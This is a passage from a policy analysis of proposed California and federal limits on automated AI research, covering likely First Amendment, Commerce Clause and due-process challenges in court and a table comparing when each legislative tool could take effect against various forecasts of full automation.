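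Audits also face a practical delay. The state doesn't have to publish its criteria for verification organisations until May 2027, and Wiblin concedes that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every laboratory in depth. An urgency law could require audits before anyone was ready to carry them out.

### What could the courts strike down?

Companies may well sue, and Wiblin expects them to argue that the laws violate free speech, reach beyond California's borders or deny them due process.

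The free-speech argument threatens disclosure rules first. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that an American law requiring a company to publish information compels it to speak. Courts have usually been lenient when the information is factual, uncontroversial and about a product. If the company has to give its opinion on a disputed subject, they apply a much stricter test that laws rarely survive.

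xAI is already testing this in a suit against AB 2013, a Californian law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law. But he used a stricter test than courts have traditionally applied to such rules, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

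The Ninth Circuit has blocked another California law, which required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children. The court objected that companies had to "opine" on harmful content. Those reports would have gone only to the state, so keeping reports confidential doesn't necessarily protect a law from being blocked. A rule that makes a developer report chip-hours should be easier to defend than one that makes it estimate its own chance of causing a catastrophe. A rule that makes it report compute used for "AI research" falls in between, because the company has to judge what counts as research.

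Bans and licences raise the question of whether an AI model's output is speech. TechFreedom, a group that opposes much technology regulation, argues that it is in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026). The legal scholar Peter Salib disagrees, arguing that neither the developer nor the user is expressing a message when a chatbot produces text. Sunstein's *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024) argues that even if an AI has no rights, restricting it may raise serious free-speech problems when the restriction affects human writers or readers. An article in Lawfare argues that safety limits on models with hazardous capabilities would survive a First Amendment challenge because courts would review them fairly leniently.

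Sunstein also stresses the difference between rules that target particular content and rules that ignore content. A compute cap applies whatever a model outputs, which should help it in court. But Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* leaves open how far free speech protects computing itself. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) concludes that the Constitution significantly constrains what governments can do about AI. Scher of MIRI, who wants strict limits, supervised that study, so this conclusion doesn't come from an opponent of regulation.

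California's cap is more vulnerable to the argument about state borders. The dormant Commerce Clause doctrine bars states from unduly burdening trade with other states. The investment firm a16z, which backs AI companies, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that some state AI proposals burden the rest of the country far more than they benefit the state. xAI made a similar claim against Colorado, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

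In 2023, however, the Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs affected. Even *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech*, from an industry group called the American Innovators Network, acknowledges that effects outside the state aren't enough by themselves to invalidate a law. An audit required before a company sells a model in California looks a lot like the pork rule, but a cap on experiments in a Texas data centre looks much less like it if nobody in California can buy the model. California would have a better argument for the cap if the researchers directing those experiments worked in San Francisco.

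The due process argument is against the emergency shutdown power, because a company would have to obey before it got a hearing. The Supreme Court has allowed this in real emergencies. In 1981 it upheld a federal law that let inspectors close dangerous surface mines immediately, as long as the owners could get a prompt hearing afterwards. California's plan includes a quick route to court, so the shutdown power may be more likely to survive a legal challenge than the disclosure rules.

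If Congress passed the same measures, the argument about state borders would disappear, but the other two would remain. A lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend a law, and AB 2013 stayed in force while xAI challenged it. But a judge could block a cap for months, which would matter a great deal if the early forecasts are right.

### Would any of this arrive in time?

Wiblin thinks full recursive self-improvement might become possible as soon as summer 2027 and wants restraints in place within nine months. His main evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up, but a speedup doesn't show that a closed loop is near. OpenAI, which benefits when investors believe its target, is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The median forecasts of the AI Futures Project's members for the full automation of software engineering fall between 2027 and 2030, but software engineering is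 only part of AI research.

Others expect a much longer wait. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Automating AI research is easier than outperforming people at every task, so it would probably happen sooner, and the researchers answered before most of the recent progress. Still, they had no stake in a particular date, and Naam's more recent estimate that the feedback loop needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger also suggests a later one.

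The dates below assume that legislators move about as fast as they plausibly could.

| Tool | Earliest plausible start | Full automation in summer 2027 | In March 2028 | In the 2040s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings in Congress | January 2027 | In time | In time | In time |
| California's shutdown power, through a special session this December | April 2027 | Just in time | In time | In time |
| California's cap, by the same route | April 2027, if officials use it at once | Just in time | In time | In time |
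| Any of California's tools, through an ordinary bill | January 2028 | Too late | Barely in time | In time |
| Widespread audits by licensed evaluators | 2028 | Too late | Probably too late | In time |
| Federal ban, licensing or cap | 2029, without Trump's support or an override | Too late | Too late | In time |

An urgency law could take effect several weeks before the April date. If the Sanders-Casar bill passed, its pause would start immediately, but licensing would take longer.

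If the early forecasts are right, only California has much chance of limiting automated research in time, and it would have to start almost immediately. If the later ones are right, rushing could do harm. Legislators might write today's definition of AI research into a law that companies have to follow for decades, or a badly drafted law might lose in court and make better laws harder to defend. A cap that officials can activate later suits both possibilities fairly well, because it imposes little burden until then. Under the early forecasts, though, officials would have to activate it within months, on evidence that people would still be arguing about.

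80,000 Hours guesses that only another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack would change Trump's position or produce enough votes to override him. It wants supporters to draft legislation now, while they have time to think. Otherwise, Congress could write the rules within days, and many of its members know very little about AI.
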